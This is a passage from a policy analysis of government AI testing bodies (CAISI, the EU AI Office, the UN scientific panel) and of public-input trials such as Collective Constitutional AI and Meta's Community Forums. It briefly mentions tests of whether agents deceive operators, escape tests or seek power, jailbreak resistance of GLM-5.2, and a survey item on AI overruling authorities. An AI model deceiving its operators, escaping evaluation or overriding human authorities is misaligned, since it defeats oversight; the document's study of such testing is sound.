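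In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates asked Trump to release the framework. There are good reasons to keep the tests secret, but the case for keeping the access rules secret is less clear. The government could publish how long it keeps a model, who may use the model and how it chooses the trusted partners without revealing any of the model's weaknesses.

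### What happened to CAISI's reports

Soon after Trump signed the order, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order. Testing continued inside the government. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which carried a Wall Street Journal report, adds that the White House had also made CAISI remove its announcement of the May agreements.

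CAISI still published some results after June. On 17 July, NIST (2026) released the centre's assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. The centre found that the model resisted jailbreaks better than other Chinese open models it had tested, but warned that people who run the model themselves can get round its safeguards. Such reports are relatively easy to publish because CAISI can test an open-weight model without the developer's goodwill. Americans mostly use American models, so they have more need of independent results on them, but those results are harder to publish.

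By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. The Associated Press reported on 8 November that the centre was no longer publishing its research. Citing two former officials who spoke anonymously, it also said that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

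Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. AISI's move to the Cabinet Office has similar risks and benefits, but the British government announced it, so Parliament knows which minister to question. Under an informal arrangement, Congress has to guess who asked for a change to a report.

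In August the Commerce Department also weakened a rule that might have protected the testers, by removing the explicit ban on political interference from its scientific integrity policy. According to a letter from the Senate Banking Committee (2026), it also removed commitments against suppressing, delaying or altering data. That letter is mainly about census and economic statistics, but a letter from Wyden (2026), a Democratic senator, lists NIST among the bodies whose data the change puts at risk. Neither letter cites a case of interference with CAISI's work.

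OpenAI has defended CAISI and asked for it to have more resources and responsibilities. OpenAI has an interest in this because it already knows CAISI as a tester, while security officials might slow its releases. It could still be right that the public learns more from a civilian tester.

### Who stopped Anthropic's models

In June, US export restrictions took Anthropic's model offline, which showed that the government could stop a model without a licensing law. CAISI had apparently tested the model a few days earlier, and officials briefed Fall on what it could do. But Transformer concludes that CAISI's evaluations had little effect on the outcome. It attributes the decision to a contest for influence among the president's advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. CAISI also played only a minor part when the administration first delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

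The government made these risk decisions without publishing an assessment or saying what level of risk it would tolerate. Without the published science that the National Academies' 1983 committee had asked for, nobody outside the government could tell whether officials had acted on evidence of danger, dislike of Anthropic, or both. A larger budget for CAISI would not change this unless someone were also required to read its findings and explain any decision that went against them.

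### Proposals to put CAISI into law

In June the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would establish CAISI in law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, which permits Congress to spend the money but does not require it to. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because he could not yet say how much the centre needed. A Senate bill sponsored by Todd Young, also a Republican, would also establish the centre in law and have it develop voluntary standards.

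A law would make the centre harder to abolish, though the OTA's example shows that Congress can leave a law in place and stop funding the office it created. The House bill would also order a study of whether to move CAISI out of NIST. According to Transformer, some members of Congress have discussed moving it to the departments of Energy, War or State, because the Commerce Department's main purpose is economic growth. The Energy Department has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies and experience with national security. But in any of those departments, more of the work would probably become secret, which would make it harder for the public to take part.

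Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, would give NIST a stronger role, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). NIST would set safety standards for frontier models, government and outside groups would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would check that developers complied. An aide suggested that national security experts should test whether models help with biological or nuclear weapons, while outside testers could examine whether agents deceive their operators or escape from a test. This division is sensible because only the first kind of test needs classified knowledge. Cantwell has not yet decided how the government would enforce the standards.

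Her plan has a better chance since the Democrats won both chambers in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Lori Trahan is also reworking the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, her original partner. The new version would require disclosures and audits when companies use AI to build better AI.

### Company promises and state auditors

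The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and technology executives signed in September 2026, relies on the companies to oversee their own models. Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026) names Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Greg Brockman of OpenAI as signatories. Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, commission outside assessments, and set up an independent board committee to receive the audit reports and ensure that the company fixes any problems.

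A board committee could be a useful check because an outside assessor's report would reach people who can overrule the managers in charge of a launch. But the Accord is voluntary and only "morally binding", and by November the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance. The board also owes its duties mainly to shareholders, who would lose money from a delay, and many of the people at risk from a cyberattack own no shares.

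Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit that works on technology and civil rights, asked what role was left for government testers if companies set up their own systems and hire their own evaluators. One answer is that CAISI could check the evaluators by repeating a sample of their tests and publishing how often it got a different result. This would give the evaluators a reason to be careful even when a developer pays them.

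Trump also set up an advisory body, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to make recommendations, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. Its subjects include cybersecurity, biosecurity and how companies report breaches. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, told the Associated Press that putting an intelligence chief in charge makes model safety look like a matter for executive secrecy. He thought consumer protection, privacy and civil rights would get less attention as a result.

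Some state legislators have turned to independent auditors instead, through SB 315 in Illinois and AB 1405 in California. A state can't easily build a laboratory to match CAISI, let alone the NSA, but it can require a company to let somebody else check its work. The auditors' independence will depend on the rules for who chooses and pays them. Companies may also face different audits in different states.

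Congress could stop states from setting their own AI rules by overriding state laws, as Anthropic's draft bill would partly do. Trahan's revised bill would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, so voters in a state that tolerates less risk could still choose stricter rules.

### Europe's AI Office

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on developers whose models pose a "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. These developers must test their models, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

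The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these developers. It can demand documents and, if those are not enough, test the model itself or have outside experts do so. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to ask a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. If a developer breaks the rules, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

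Unlike pesticide makers, AI developers can launch a product without the European Commission's approval. The AI Office can ask questions about a model at any time, but withdrawing an open-weight model would not recover the copies already downloaded.

Two other bodies advise the office. One is a scientific panel of up to 60 experts, who must be independent of AI developers. The panel can send the office a formal alert about a dangerous model, which can lead to an evaluation. The other is an advisory forum with members from industry, small companies, civil society and universities. The Commission chooses the members of both. A charity might get a seat on the forum, but a person without an organisation has little chance of one, as with the OTA's advisory panels.

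Europe came closest to collective decision-making when it drafted the Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can meet their duties under the Act. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part, including developers, researchers and civil society groups. Thirteen independent experts, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting in four working groups. They published three drafts for comment before the final version of July 2025.

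Participants disagree about how fair this was. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that investigate lobbying, complained in April 2025 that the model developers had privileged access, including their own workshops with the experts in charge. Meta refused to sign the Code because it thought the text went further than the Act. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and many others signed, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

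Meta objected to the result and the lobbying watchdogs objected to the procedure, so the fact that both sides complained does not show that the process was balanced. Meeting the developers separately had some justification, since only they know what a test would cost them or which records they keep. But civil society groups could not answer arguments they had not heard. Publishing a full record of those meetings, with trade secrets removed, would have resolved much of the complaint about procedure.

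The Code's participants also left companies to decide how much systemic risk is acceptable, and agreed only on a procedure for doing so. A developer that signs must write down its criteria, apply them and report to the AI Office. The office can challenge those criteria, but Europeans have no published figure, like NICE's threshold, to compare them with.

The EU's AI Office is the closest existing body to a hub. It can test models, take alerts from scientists, hear organised groups and support an order to withdraw a product, all within one legal system. But ordinary citizens have no way to influence the level of risk it accepts. On the scale of four powers, the Office consults organised groups and mostly informs other people.

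Another weakness is that the office, like the AEC, has to promote the technology it regulates, and the European Commission badly wants European companies to catch up with American ones. The conflict is less direct than it was at the AEC, because the leading developers are mostly foreign and the law sets out their duties in some detail. A case against a European developer such as Mistral would show more clearly whether the office can do both jobs.

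### Science and politics at the United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 members, who serve as individuals rather than government representatives. No more than two can share a nationality or an employer. They include Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026, and the United States voted against.

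The panel reviews existing research and reports every year on what it means, without recommending policies. It does not cover military uses of AI. Governments discuss the findings in the Global Dialogue, where companies, researchers and civil society groups can also take part. The General Assembly scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

This separation resembles that of the IPCC, but governments do not approve the panel's report line by line, so the scientists can write faster and more freely. It also means that governments have not committed themselves to the wording, and one that dislikes a conclusion can ignore it more easily. The American vote suggests that the United States, the most important government for frontier AI, may ignore the panel's conclusions.

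Neither body can make a developer hand over a model, and the panel has no laboratory. It can tell governments without a testing centre what researchers elsewhere have found, which is valuable to most of the UN's members. But if a model comes out a month after the panel finishes a report, those governments will have to rely on the developer or on another country's testers.

### What one institute can tell another

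National testing institutes formed an international network. At its first meeting, which the United States organised, members promised to share research, test results and technical tools "as appropriate". *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes a way to decide what is appropriate. A British or American institute would ask whether the information could expose trade secrets and whether a leak could threaten national security.

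Thurnherr thinks institutes should share some things by default, such as testing standards, software like Inspect, methods for estimating risk, and definitions of an AI incident. Common standards would be especially useful for testing agents. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely agents act in the real world. For example, a test that checks only whether an agent booked the right flight will miss a serious mistake it made while booking it.

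Institutes would decide case by case whether to share other material, including detailed testing methods, forecasts, and test results after a model's release. A method for drawing out a dangerous ability could help an attacker do the same. Institutes would normally keep pre-release results and the models themselves in-house, or share them only with a trusted ally. If a rival company learned from a foreign institute what a new model could do, the model's developer would probably be less willing to give access next time.

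The results that would be most useful before a release are therefore the hardest to share. A country with no frontier developer would get the method in advance but would get the results too late to act on them. The United Kingdom and the United States have a memorandum on sharing research and testing, but the access dispute of 2026 showed that even this partnership does not guarantee early access.

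The EU's AI Office can demand information from developers, but it has to protect their trade secrets. It therefore cannot share all the evidence it gathers, and a test in Brussels will not necessarily help regulators in Nairobi or Tokyo.

Sharing also has a less obvious drawback, which is that institutes using the same tests will all have the same blind spots. Suppose three institutes each have a 30 per cent chance of missing a certain flaw. If their tests are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 2.7 per cent (0.3^3). If they all run the same test and get the same result, it is still 30 per cent. The figures are invented, but they show why institutes should share standards for reporting results and still design some tests separately.

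Institutes in different countries can reasonably aim to agree on how large a risk is, but Thurnherr notes that each country may want to decide for itself how much of that risk to accept. Leaving that decision to each country works well when the harm stays within its borders. But criminals could use a model that one government accepted to attack hospitals abroad, where patients had no say in the decision.

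### How the three arrangements compare

| | United States | European Union | United Nations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the questions? | Commerce for CAISI, the NSA for classified cyber tests | The AI Act and the AI Office | The panel, within limits set by the General Assembly |
| Who tests? | CAISI, security agencies and evaluators hired by companies | Developers first, then the AI Office or its experts if needed | Nobody, since the panel reviews existing research |
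| Who pays and grants access? | Congress pays, developers give access voluntarily | The EU pays, developers must give access on request | The UN and donors pay, with no right of access |
| How does the public take part? | Through Congress and state legislatures | Organised groups advise and helped to draft the Code | Organised groups can join the Dialogue |
| Who decides? | Developers, unless the government finds another power to use | Developers first, but the Commission can restrict a model | Each government |

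The UN panel is probably the least dependent on any single government or company, but it has the least to protect, because its findings can't block a product. CAISI has been more exposed, because its work affects companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars and no law protects its director or its reports. The AI Office has a firm legal basis, but its staff work for an institution that wants the industry to grow.

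Legal power over access does not by itself produce better tests. American developers have voluntarily given CAISI unreleased models with their safeguards removed. The EU can compel a reluctant developer to cooperate, but it needs staff who know what to ask for and how to use it. The United States has had better access in practice, but the EU has a stronger guarantee that access will continue after an unwelcome report.

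None of the three gives ordinary people a say in how much risk to accept. American voters can at least replace the legislators who write the rules, as they did in November 2026, when more than half said in an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. But voters cannot use an election to specify whether the NSA should accept one serious cyberattack a year or one every ten years.

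The Commission has clearer power over products than the American government does, but only in the European market. If a chatbot gives European patients dangerous advice, withdrawing it from that market removes most of the danger. Withdrawal would not be enough for a model that helps people attack computer networks, since a criminal outside Europe could still use it against a hospital in Lyon. The United States could stop such a model at its source, because most of the leading developers are American, but it has no published rule for deciding when to do so.

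## Trials and surveys of public input on AI risk

Since 2023, several organisations have asked members of the public more specific questions about AI than any election allows. Their trials provide fairly good evidence that people without technical training can name risks worth testing for, but much less evidence that developers changed anything as a result.

### The 2023 assembly on AI risks

In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,000 Americans which risks from large language models, the systems behind chatbots, they most wanted measured and reduced. OpenAI agreed to be a "committed audience", meaning it would meet some of the participants and respond to the results. The organisers called the exercise an "alignment assembly", but it was closer to an interactive survey than to a citizens' assembly, where a randomly chosen group meets for several days.

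The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) reports that its sample matched the US population in gender, age, income and region. Participants used All Our Ideas, a website that shows two statements at a time and asks which one they prefer. The question was about "making AI safe for the public", and every statement completed the sentence "I want to make sure…". Participants could also add statements for others to judge. After the organisers removed duplicates and unsuitable entries, 136 statements remained, 92 written by the organisers and 44 by participants.

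The website ranked the statements by how often they won. The organisers describe the score as a ratio of wins to losses, but the numbers make more sense as percentages of comparisons won, so a score of 67 would mean a statement won about two-thirds of the time.

| Rank | What people wanted to make sure of | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People fully understand AI systems and do not rely too much on something they don't understand | 67 |
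| 2 | There is enough regulation to make AI good for society | 66 |
| 3 | Controls check facts, detect hate speech and planned violence, and stop answers to harmful questions | 64 |
| 4 | People use AI to help and not to hurt | 64 |
| 5 | Nobody uses AI for subversive purposes, and developers are open about what each part does | 63 |

Participants had written all five. If it made no difference who wrote a statement, the chance of this would be about 0.3 per cent. So participants had added something the organisers' list lacked, although it may have been appealing wording as much as new ideas. Few people would vote against using AI to help and not to hurt, but such a statement is of little use to a tester.

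The order within the top five probably means little, because only 4 points separate first place from fifth. If each statement took part in 300 comparisons (an invented number), the margin of error on a score of about 65 would be roughly 5 points either way.

A demand to drop regulation and let AI "run wild" came last. The organisers reasonably concluded from the ranking that people wanted regulation. But comparing pairs of statements only shows which concerns people put first. It can't show how much risk they would accept or what they would give up to avoid it, because voters could choose safety without giving anything up.

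### Turning the ranking into tests

The organisers focused on evaluations because they thought policy depends on knowing how models behave, and because researchers could design a separate test for each concern. They sorted the statements into 15 categories and suggested ways to assess them. The table shows the six categories with the highest average scores.

| Category | Statements | Possible assessment |
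|---|---|---|
| Oversight | 5 | Review a company's rules on monitoring its systems and on access for researchers |
| Understanding | 5 | Test whether a model's answers are explainable, and study what users believe about it |
| Governance | 32 | Review a company's policies on transparency, accountability and reducing risk |
| Misuse | 19 | Test how well a model spreads disinformation or works out private information |
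| Performance and truthfulness | 12 | Measure how often a model makes things up, and on which subjects |
| Advanced AI | 10 | Test for power-seeking and other behaviour that could lead to loss of control |

The three highest categories concern how people manage risks rather than particular harms. An evaluation centre would need to inspect companies as well as models to assess that management. Among the harms, misuse ranked highest, and loss of control ranked above diversity and inclusion. Clark's plan for the British taskforce had a similar order. But the category averages depend partly on which statements the organisers wrote for each category.

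The top statement, which concerned overreliance, led to the most useful idea for testers. The Collective Intelligence Project defined overreliance as taking less part in decisions, accepting a model's answers uncritically and neglecting other sources of information. It suggested measuring how often people believe a false claim from a model compared with the same claim from a person. It also wanted longer studies of whether people who use chatbots lose skills. OpenAI had already discussed overreliance in its published report on GPT-4's risks, but the participants gave testers a reason to treat it as more important.

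### What OpenAI did with the results

Six participants then met OpenAI. The organisers had contacted the first few people who volunteered and spoken to each for 15 to 30 minutes to check that they were serious, so the six did not represent the whole sample, but they helped explain what the ranking meant. One woman compared ChatGPT to satellite navigation, which had stopped people memorising routes. She feared that people would likewise lose the ability to think critically, and said she was already becoming dependent on ChatGPT.

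OpenAI had sent the poll to some ChatGPT users and attended the meeting. In a published reply of two paragraphs, it agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation and a clearer explanation, and described work it was already doing, such as funding ten teams to experiment with democratic input. It did not promise a particular test, a deadline or a change to any release. Citizens Foundation's *AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), an account by the organisation behind All Our Ideas, mentions the same steps by OpenAI and no later ones.

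OpenAI had promised only to consider the results and respond, and it did both. Of the four degrees of public power, this promise comes closest to advice with a duty to reply. A full reply would have answered each of the six recommendations, but OpenAI's did not directly address, for example, the organisers' request that companies show they enforce their rules against misuse.

### Anthropic's public constitution

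Anthropic trains its models with Constitutional AI, a method in which a model learns to follow a written list of principles, called a constitution. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate such a list more easily than the choices of the paid workers who rate answers in other training methods. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked members of the public to write a constitution.

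*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with 1,002 American adults, recruited to match the population in age, gender, income and region. The organisers excluded anyone who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with family or friends, because answers in an earlier pilot without this filter had been poor. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's statements on Polis, a website for large online discussions. They had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per person. The organisers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates and unsuitable entries.

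The researchers did not simply pick the statements with the most votes. Software divided participants into two groups with different patterns of opinion, one nearly twice as large as the other. For each statement, the researchers multiplied the estimated probability that a member of the first group would agree by the same probability for the second:

score = P(agree | group 1) × P(agree | group 2)

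Suppose the first group is twice as large as the second, and 98 per cent of the first group but only 62 per cent of the second agree with a statement. Overall support is 86 per cent, and the score is 0.98 × 0.62, or about 0.61. If 86 per cent of each group agree with another statement, overall support is the same, but the score is about 0.74. The lowest score among the statements included in the constitution was about 0.72, so only the second statement would have qualified.

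The method partly answers the complaint in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that the process is a kind of majority rule, because a large group could not outvote a smaller one that clearly disagreed. But it protects only groups that the software identifies, and here the software identified two. A religious minority making up 3 per cent of the sample could object strongly to a principle without changing either group's average much.

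Huang and colleagues then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. The public's model showed less bias on a test covering nine social dimensions, and the two models did about equally well on language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious subjects, the public's model tended to reframe the question positively rather than refuse to answer.

It is less certain that the public's values caused the improvement. The researchers merged repeated ideas in the public's list, while Anthropic's list kept its repetitions (the word "harmless" appears six times), so the two lists differed in form as well as content. The researchers also had no direct measure of how closely a model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any specific principle.

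The public's model was for research, but *Democratic AI is Possible* reports that Anthropic used one clause from the public's list to train a model it released. This is the clearest effect any of these trials had on a product, though it was small. The clause also concerned how a chatbot should behave, not whether its developer should release it.

### Meta's Community Forums

Participants in the two American surveys voted without first hearing from experts, whereas those in Meta's Community Forum of October 2023 could hear from experts first. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) report in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* that 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States spent a weekend discussing how chatbots should treat their users. They met online in small groups, where software managed the speaking queue and encouraged quiet members to join in. Each group agreed on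 questions for experts, who answered them in larger sessions. Participants gave their opinions on 38 proposals, including whether chatbots should remember past conversations and whether people should be able to have romantic relationships with them.

The researchers surveyed participants before and after the event, along with 1,108 people who did not take part. This design measures the effect of discussion better than that of either American survey, which recorded opinions only once. The researchers assigned people who had expressed interest either to the forum or to the comparison group, but only 39 per cent of those invited to the forum completed it, compared with 74 per cent in the comparison group, which only had to fill in surveys. The comparison is therefore imperfect, because people who spent a weekend at the forum may have differed from those who only answered questions.

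Chang and colleagues say that their weighted results apply to the general population of each country, which seems too strong. The polling company YouGov first interviewed about 16,300 people, of whom a third were interested in the forum and about 9 per cent took part. Weighting can correct for having too many older people or graduates, but not too many people who like discussing chatbots.

Participants became more favourable to AI in all four countries. The share who thought AI had a positive impact rose from 66 to 75 per cent in Spain and from 50 to 54 per cent in the United States. The share who had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot also rose by 7 to 12 percentage points, so some people may have changed their minds because they tried one. The views of people who used chatbots and people who didn't generally grew closer.

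In *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, Meta's governance director, Broxmeyer (2024), said the company was publishing the results of a community forum on AI so that other companies, researchers and governments could benefit. She promised another forum in more countries. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2025) describes a forum held in October 2024 on AI agents, including how they should personalise what they do for users. An unofficial copy of a Meta page lists 887 participants in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. Nobody at either forum had to decide what chance of a serious accident would justify keeping a product off the market.

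### The Global Dialogues and who people trust to decide

The Collective Intelligence Project held six Global Dialogues in 2025, with more than 10,000 participants in over 70 countries, according to *Democracy and AI*, its review of that year. AI software helped run and translate the discussions, which were meant to record what people thought after considering trade-offs and other views. People in different places shared concerns about fairness and misinformation, and wanted explanations and a way to challenge automated decisions.

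Two of the published results bear on who should decide:

- 58 per cent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local elected representatives.
- 28 per cent agreed that AI should overrule existing rules or authorities when it works out that this would lead to a better result.

The first result is weak evidence that people want AI to govern them. Someone can think a machine could make better decisions than the local council and still want to be able to vote the council out. The second question was about what AI should do, and far fewer people agreed. Agree-or-disagree questions also tend to get more agreement than questions that offer a choice. The review doesn't give figures by country or the number of people who answered each question, so these results are best treated as rough indications.

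Neither question measures risk tolerance. A survey that did would have to name a harm, its probability and the benefit of accepting it. For example, it could ask whether people would accept one serious cyberattack a year, or only one every ten years, in return for better tools to defend hospitals. It would then have to ask who should make that choice, and offer developers, elected politicians, regulators and citizens' panels as answers.

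The Collective Intelligence Project has also built Weval, a system that turns public input into tests of AI models. For one project, about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives considered what would make a model politically unbiased. They produced 400 test questions and 107 criteria for judging the answers, with over 70 per cent agreement across political groups. Kyle had said that British testers should not decide what counts as bias because they are not politicians. This project suggests that the public could define bias and leave the testers to apply the definition.

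Local groups can also find problems that a distant laboratory would miss. Before Sri Lanka's 2025 local elections, the project and its Sri Lankan partners asked chatbots practical questions about voting. Most models gave generic, irrelevant answers, often even when the question included local details. In India, a similar programme collected more than 25,000 questions in 11 languages on subjects such as health, farming and the law.

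The Collective Intelligence Project says that Meta, the AI company Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American institutes used the dialogues to question their assumptions and choose what to evaluate. It also says that Weval influenced decisions about safety and release. The review doesn't name any test that an institute added or any release that a company changed. The organisation has an interest in showing that its work matters. Its claims may well be true, but it would be much better evidence if a developer or an institute published what it had changed and why.

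### Where the trials stand on the Democracy Levels

The ladder of public power in *Democratic AI is Possible*, called the Democracy Levels, takes some of its inspiration from the levels of automation in self-driving cars. The paper applies it to a company's rules on persuasion by AI:

- At L0, the company writes the rules alone.
- At L1, the public makes recommendations, and the company interprets them as it likes.
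- At L2, the public writes rules that take effect unless the company rejects or changes them through a procedure it set in advance.
- At L3, the public's rules are binding, provided they are feasible.
- At L4, a binding process starts automatically in circumstances the company specified earlier, for instance when it is about to deploy a new model.
- At L5, a democratic system also decides when and how to hold such processes.

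The paper places Anthropic's public constitution and Meta's forums on AI at L1. The 2023 assembly and the Global Dialogues also fit its definition of L1, because their results inform developers but don't take effect by default.

| Trial | Participants | What they did | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assembly, 2023 | 1,000 Americans | Ranked statements in pairs | A short written reply from OpenAI |
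| Public constitution, 2023 | 1,002 Americans | Wrote principles and voted on them | A research model, and one clause in a released model |
| Meta's forum, 2023 | 1,545 people in four countries | Discussed 38 proposals and questioned experts | Published opinions for Meta to consider |
| Global Dialogues, 2025 | Over 10,000 people in more than 70 countries | Took part in discussions run with AI | Use by developers and governments, according to the organiser |

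A higher level is not always better, because the framework also has criteria for whether participants represented the population, had good information and produced something specific enough to carry out. For example, the paper puts the rulings of Meta's Oversight Board on individual posts at L4, because Meta has to carry them out, but notes that the board was not designed to represent the public. Several of the paper's contributors work at Meta or at organisations that develop democratic processes, so they have some interest in seeing such processes used more widely. However, they put Meta's own forums near the bottom of the scale.

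### Public input in company and national policy

The trials have had little visible influence on how developers set their risk tolerance. Almost all of the twelve developers in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored zero on seeking outside guidance or public input about it. The only exception the review describes is Google DeepMind, which got 10 per cent for mentioning research and information from industry forums, neither of which is public input. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had taken part in public trials by then, but kept them separate from the policies that define when a model is too dangerous.

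Those policies contain choices that the public could reasonably discuss. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For some kinds of misuse, xAI uses a threshold of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Neither company says what probability of such harm it would accept. People can have a view on whether the threshold should be 100 deaths or several thousand without knowing how a language model works.

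Governments consult the public more often, at least on paper. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report published in Beijing that November, assessed how prepared 24 countries were to govern AI. One of its 22 indicators covers public participation, media oversight, risk communication and AI literacy. It consists of five yes-or-no tests:

- The government has consulted the public on an AI policy or law since 2024.
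- It has published a summary of the comments or explained how it dealt with them.
- People can get official advice about AI risks.
- The country has a national programme to teach people about AI.
- People can use an official channel to complain about AI or report problems.

A country needs all five to reach the top tier. To reach the second, it must have consulted the public and either explained its response or provided a complaints channel. Nearly 40 per cent of the countries reached one of these tiers, which the report calls "relatively stable arrangements".

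This is a low standard for public influence. A government can reach the second of the five tiers by holding one consultation and running a complaints line, without replying to anyone. It can reach the fourth with a literacy programme alone. None of the tests covers whether the people consulted resembled the population or whether a decision changed. The World Internet Conference asks the public to report harms, take part in discussions of risk and watch over those in charge, but leaves the decisions to governments and companies. The researchers relied on published documents and acknowledge that they may have missed some countries' arrangements.

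### Whether the subject is too technical

The trials give critics some support. When Huang and colleagues ran pilots without example statements, participants were often confused and made suggestions outside the scope of the exercise. The researchers also excluded people who knew nothing about generative AI, which suggests that asking everyone the same questions without preparation does not work. One participant in the 2023 assembly found out only at the meeting with OpenAI that a chatbot does not learn directly from its conversations with him.

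But he did learn it in one conversation, and participants in Meta's forum also became better informed on at least one point. The share who agreed that chatbots repeat biases from their training data rose by more than 11 percentage points in Spain and the United States, though by less than 4 in Brazil and Germany. A few hours of preparation therefore seem to help, though more in some countries than in others.

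Preparing people who know little about AI takes longer than excluding them from the sample, but excluding them is a poor alternative. They may still suffer from a cyberattack or lose a job, and leaving them out makes the public look better informed than it is.

None of these exercises shows that a public panel could set a numerical risk tolerance. Participants ranked concerns, wrote principles and judged how chatbots should behave. They did not have to compare a 1 per cent chance of disaster with a 0.1 per cent chance, which many people, including some experts, find difficult. The trials support asking the public which harms matter most and which trade-offs are acceptable. A panel that had to choose a number would need the testers to show what each option meant in practice.

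### How organisers shape the answers

Organisers made important choices before anyone voted. In the 2023 assembly they wrote two-thirds of the statements and deleted any that they thought nobody could act on. One deleted statement was that humankind "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL". That does not help someone design a test, but in a decision about risk it is a clear answer that the acceptable level is zero. They also worded the question as if companies would go on making AI and only had to make it safe.

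In Anthropic's trial, the organisers supplied 21 starting statements, seven of them based on the company's own constitution. They removed a proposal that AI should report illegal activity, because changing a constitution could not make the model do so. Meta chose the four countries for its 2023 forum, all of which had many Meta users. Participants could question experts, as in a Danish consensus conference, but they discussed proposals prepared for them.

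Participants could still depart somewhat from what the organisers expected. The winning statements in the 2023 assembly came from participants. Huang and colleagues think their starting statements had little effect because only the first few voters were more likely to see them. They also published the anonymised votes and their code, so anyone could try a different rule for choosing statements.

Meta's forum is harder to judge. An independent committee checked the briefing materials, which included arguments for and against each proposal. Yet after a weekend organised with a company that sells AI products, participants liked AI better and were less worried that it would damage students' critical thinking. The materials may have corrected exaggerated fears, or they may have been slightly biased. Participants also became more aware of biased training data, so the event is unlikely to have been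 pure promotion. An evaluation centre would face less suspicion if someone other than the developer and the testers chose the questions and experts.

### Speed

Public discussion can be quick, but the results have taken months to publish. Voting in the 2023 assembly took two weeks in June, and the report came out in October. Meta's forum took a weekend in October 2023, and the results came out the following April. Results from the 2024 forum also came out six months after the discussion. At the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of hacking tasks that models can complete would grow to about 2.4 times its starting value in six months.

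That matters less for participants' general priorities than it would if they had judged a particular model, since overreliance did not become less important when OpenAI released its next model. *Democratic AI is Possible* argues that democratic processes need not be slow if organisations invest in better ones. The Global Dialogues offer some support, since six were held in a single year. But a standing programme of general questions every two months is still too slow for a developer that wants an answer about one release within days.

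### No duty to act

The organisers told recruits for the 2023 assembly that it would inform decisions at leading AI laboratories. A thousand people took part, and the published result was a reply that committed OpenAI to nothing specific. It is similarly hard to find a decision that NICE's Citizens Council changed. If public input often has so little visible effect, people will have good reason to decline future invitations, and those who still accept may become less and less representative of the public.

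Developers can reply that they need some discretion, because some suggestions are technically impossible and no company could carry out an order to use AI only for good. *Democratic AI is Possible* itself warns against making a poorly informed decision binding. But these are reasons for rejecting particular proposals, and a company can publish its reasons when it rejects one.

Anthropic came closest to giving up some of its discretion, since it trained a model on the statements that scored best across both groups of participants. According to the paper, the trial could have reached L2 if Anthropic had set out beforehand how it would edit the public's principles and on what grounds it would accept or reject them. Anthropic could have done this without a new law or a larger sample, by publishing its rules before it saw the answers.
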